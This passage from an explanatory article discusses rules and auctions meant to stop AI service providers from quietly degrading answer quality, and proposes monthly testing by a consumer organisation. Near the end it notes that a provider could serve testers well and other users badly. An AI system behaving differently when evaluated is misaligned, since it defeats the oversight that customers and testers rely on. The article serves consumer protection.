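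Suppose three honest providers would give the customer 10, 8 and 5 cents of value per question. The best provider wins but only has to deliver 8 cents, so it can use a slightly cheaper model and keep the savings. Cao and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can guarantee the customer a better result in the long run. No rival could offer more than 8 cents, so the customer would gain nothing by leaving the winner.

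The guarantee is for customers with a great many questions. With 10,000 questions and one possible setting of the rule, each provider would get 100 questions in the test. The rule also has to allow for some bad luck in the main stage, and increasing the number of questions from 10,000 to a million only roughly halves this allowance.

The customer must also be able to judge every answer. A company that uses AI to sort invoices can do this, at least for a sample, but most people with a tax question can't. The rule also works only because the customer has promised to leave when quality falls. The loyal subscriber in the tax-form example is vulnerable because the provider expects them to stay.

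*Test-Time Compute Games* proposes an auction instead, in which providers compete to serve a user. The auction is meant for providers that charge for computing and so tend to use too much of it. It would need changes to protect loyal subscribers who pay a flat fee.

A consumer organisation could adapt the contract for people who can't test chatbots themselves. It could score several services on the same tasks every month, negotiate a group subscription with the best one and move all its members if quality fell below the agreed level. The tests would have to use members' accounts, because otherwise the provider could serve the testers well and everyone else badly. Members would also have to accept being moved, even those with years of conversations saved with the old provider.
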